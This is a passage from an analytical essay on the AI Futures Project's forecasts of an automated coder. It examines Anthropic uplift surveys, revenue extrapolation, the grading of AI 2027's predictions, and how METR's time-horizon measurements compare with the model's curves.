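| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The figure of 32 is the median requirement in the full model. The present uplift of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The figure of 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. The simple version has no singularity. In the full model, the gain also grows almost exponentially for a long time, and it accelerates only as AI approaches the last coding tasks.

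Replacing the time horizon with uplift makes the threshold clearer but the data worse. The doubling time relies heavily on two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, which gave uplifts of 1.25 and 4. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. Taken literally, the surveys imply a doubling time of two months, which the group lengthened to 3.5 because Claude Mythos Preview had been above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because colleagues felt that progress was slower. With the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported later in the year, the model would put the automated coder about four months away.

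A reader of the AI Futures Project update made the more basic objection that a speedup of any size does not show that AI could do the work without programmers. People who do a twentieth of the original work may still be indispensable, so the reader argued that evidence about AI working alone should count for more than evidence about how much it helps programmers.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the model, the index rises by 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold revenue growth each year, but the forecasters assumed that revenue would grow only fivefold to sevenfold. They then guessed how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

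All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and fed them into the same model of effective compute. The group acknowledges that it may have steered towards its existing views without noticing. It tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his.

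The overall forecasts became only slightly earlier. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The group also began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use new algorithms, a delay like the one in Ord's objection. This lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs. The group also made explicit that its dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date will not count against the forecast if a government or company deliberately slows development.

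### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared 15 quantitative predictions from its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. The story had the top score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The estimated effect of AI on research was also behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting effect.

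The 65% figure depends on how the group combined the scores. Its main aggregates, which average over categories, range from 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction scores 84%. The group preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

In August 2026 the group estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from the grading rather than faster progress, since the group dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where the result had been poor. The largest remaining error was in a survey measure of how prominent AI is in public opinion. The group suspected that it had chosen a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter trusted the survey more than the forecasters'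 impressions, which come from people unusually interested in AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also counted the story's mid-2026 chapter as a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the story's calendar. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These dates are based on the story's transition at the start of 2027. If they were based on its superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027, a 75% pace would give late 2027.

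Stretching the calendar assumes that reality is following the story's accelerating path at a lower speed. But steady exponential growth can produce the same scores. Suppose the story's horizon follows the 10% rule, and the real one starts with the same doubling time of 4.5 months but keeps it constant. Reality is then at 92% of the story's pace after one year, 81% after two and 71% after three. A score of 70% to 90% is therefore what we would expect if horizons were not accelerating, in which case the stretched calendar would give dates that are too early.

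### The original curve and METR's measurements

The best way to test the April 2025 model is to compare its forecasts with measurements of the quantity it extrapolated, the 80% horizon. The table gives this horizon on the model's two main curves, assuming a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and no speedups from AI.

| Start of the curve | Date | 10% rule | Constant doubling time |
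|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | May 2026 | 4.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| April 2025 | May 2026 | 2.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| January 2025 | May 2027 | 151 hours | 19 hours |
| April 2025 | May 2027 | 52 hours | 12 hours |

METR's best measured value in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. Which curve fits this value better depends on the starting date. If the curves start in January 2025, the value is almost on the exponential and well below the hyperbola, but if they start in April, when the simulation began, it is above both and closer to the hyperbola.

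The speedups matter just as much. With Lifland's central values and an April start, the formula in the published code raises the hyperbola to 6.4 hours in May 2026, twice the measured value. With the interpolation error corrected, it gives 3.2 hours, almost exactly the measured value. The AI Futures Project found a similarly close match in its February grading. Measured horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve on the *AI 2027* website.

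METR's change of task suite weakens all these comparisons. The 15-minute figure came from the old suite, and the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes came from the one METR introduced in January 2026, on which GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer. If the new tasks lengthened the best 80% horizon by as much, that horizon would have been about two hours on the old suite, close to the exponential counted from April. The first year's measurements are therefore equally compatible with the hyperbola and the exponential in the original forecast.

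By May 2027 the two curves that start in January 2025 differ by a factor of eight, which is larger than METR's usual error. The two that start in April differ by a factor of more than four. A measurement at that point could tell the curves apart, provided that METR has enough long tasks. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when the curves diverge. The longer tasks METR added in November 2026 make that less likely, but they also mean that the task suite will have changed again between the forecast and its test.
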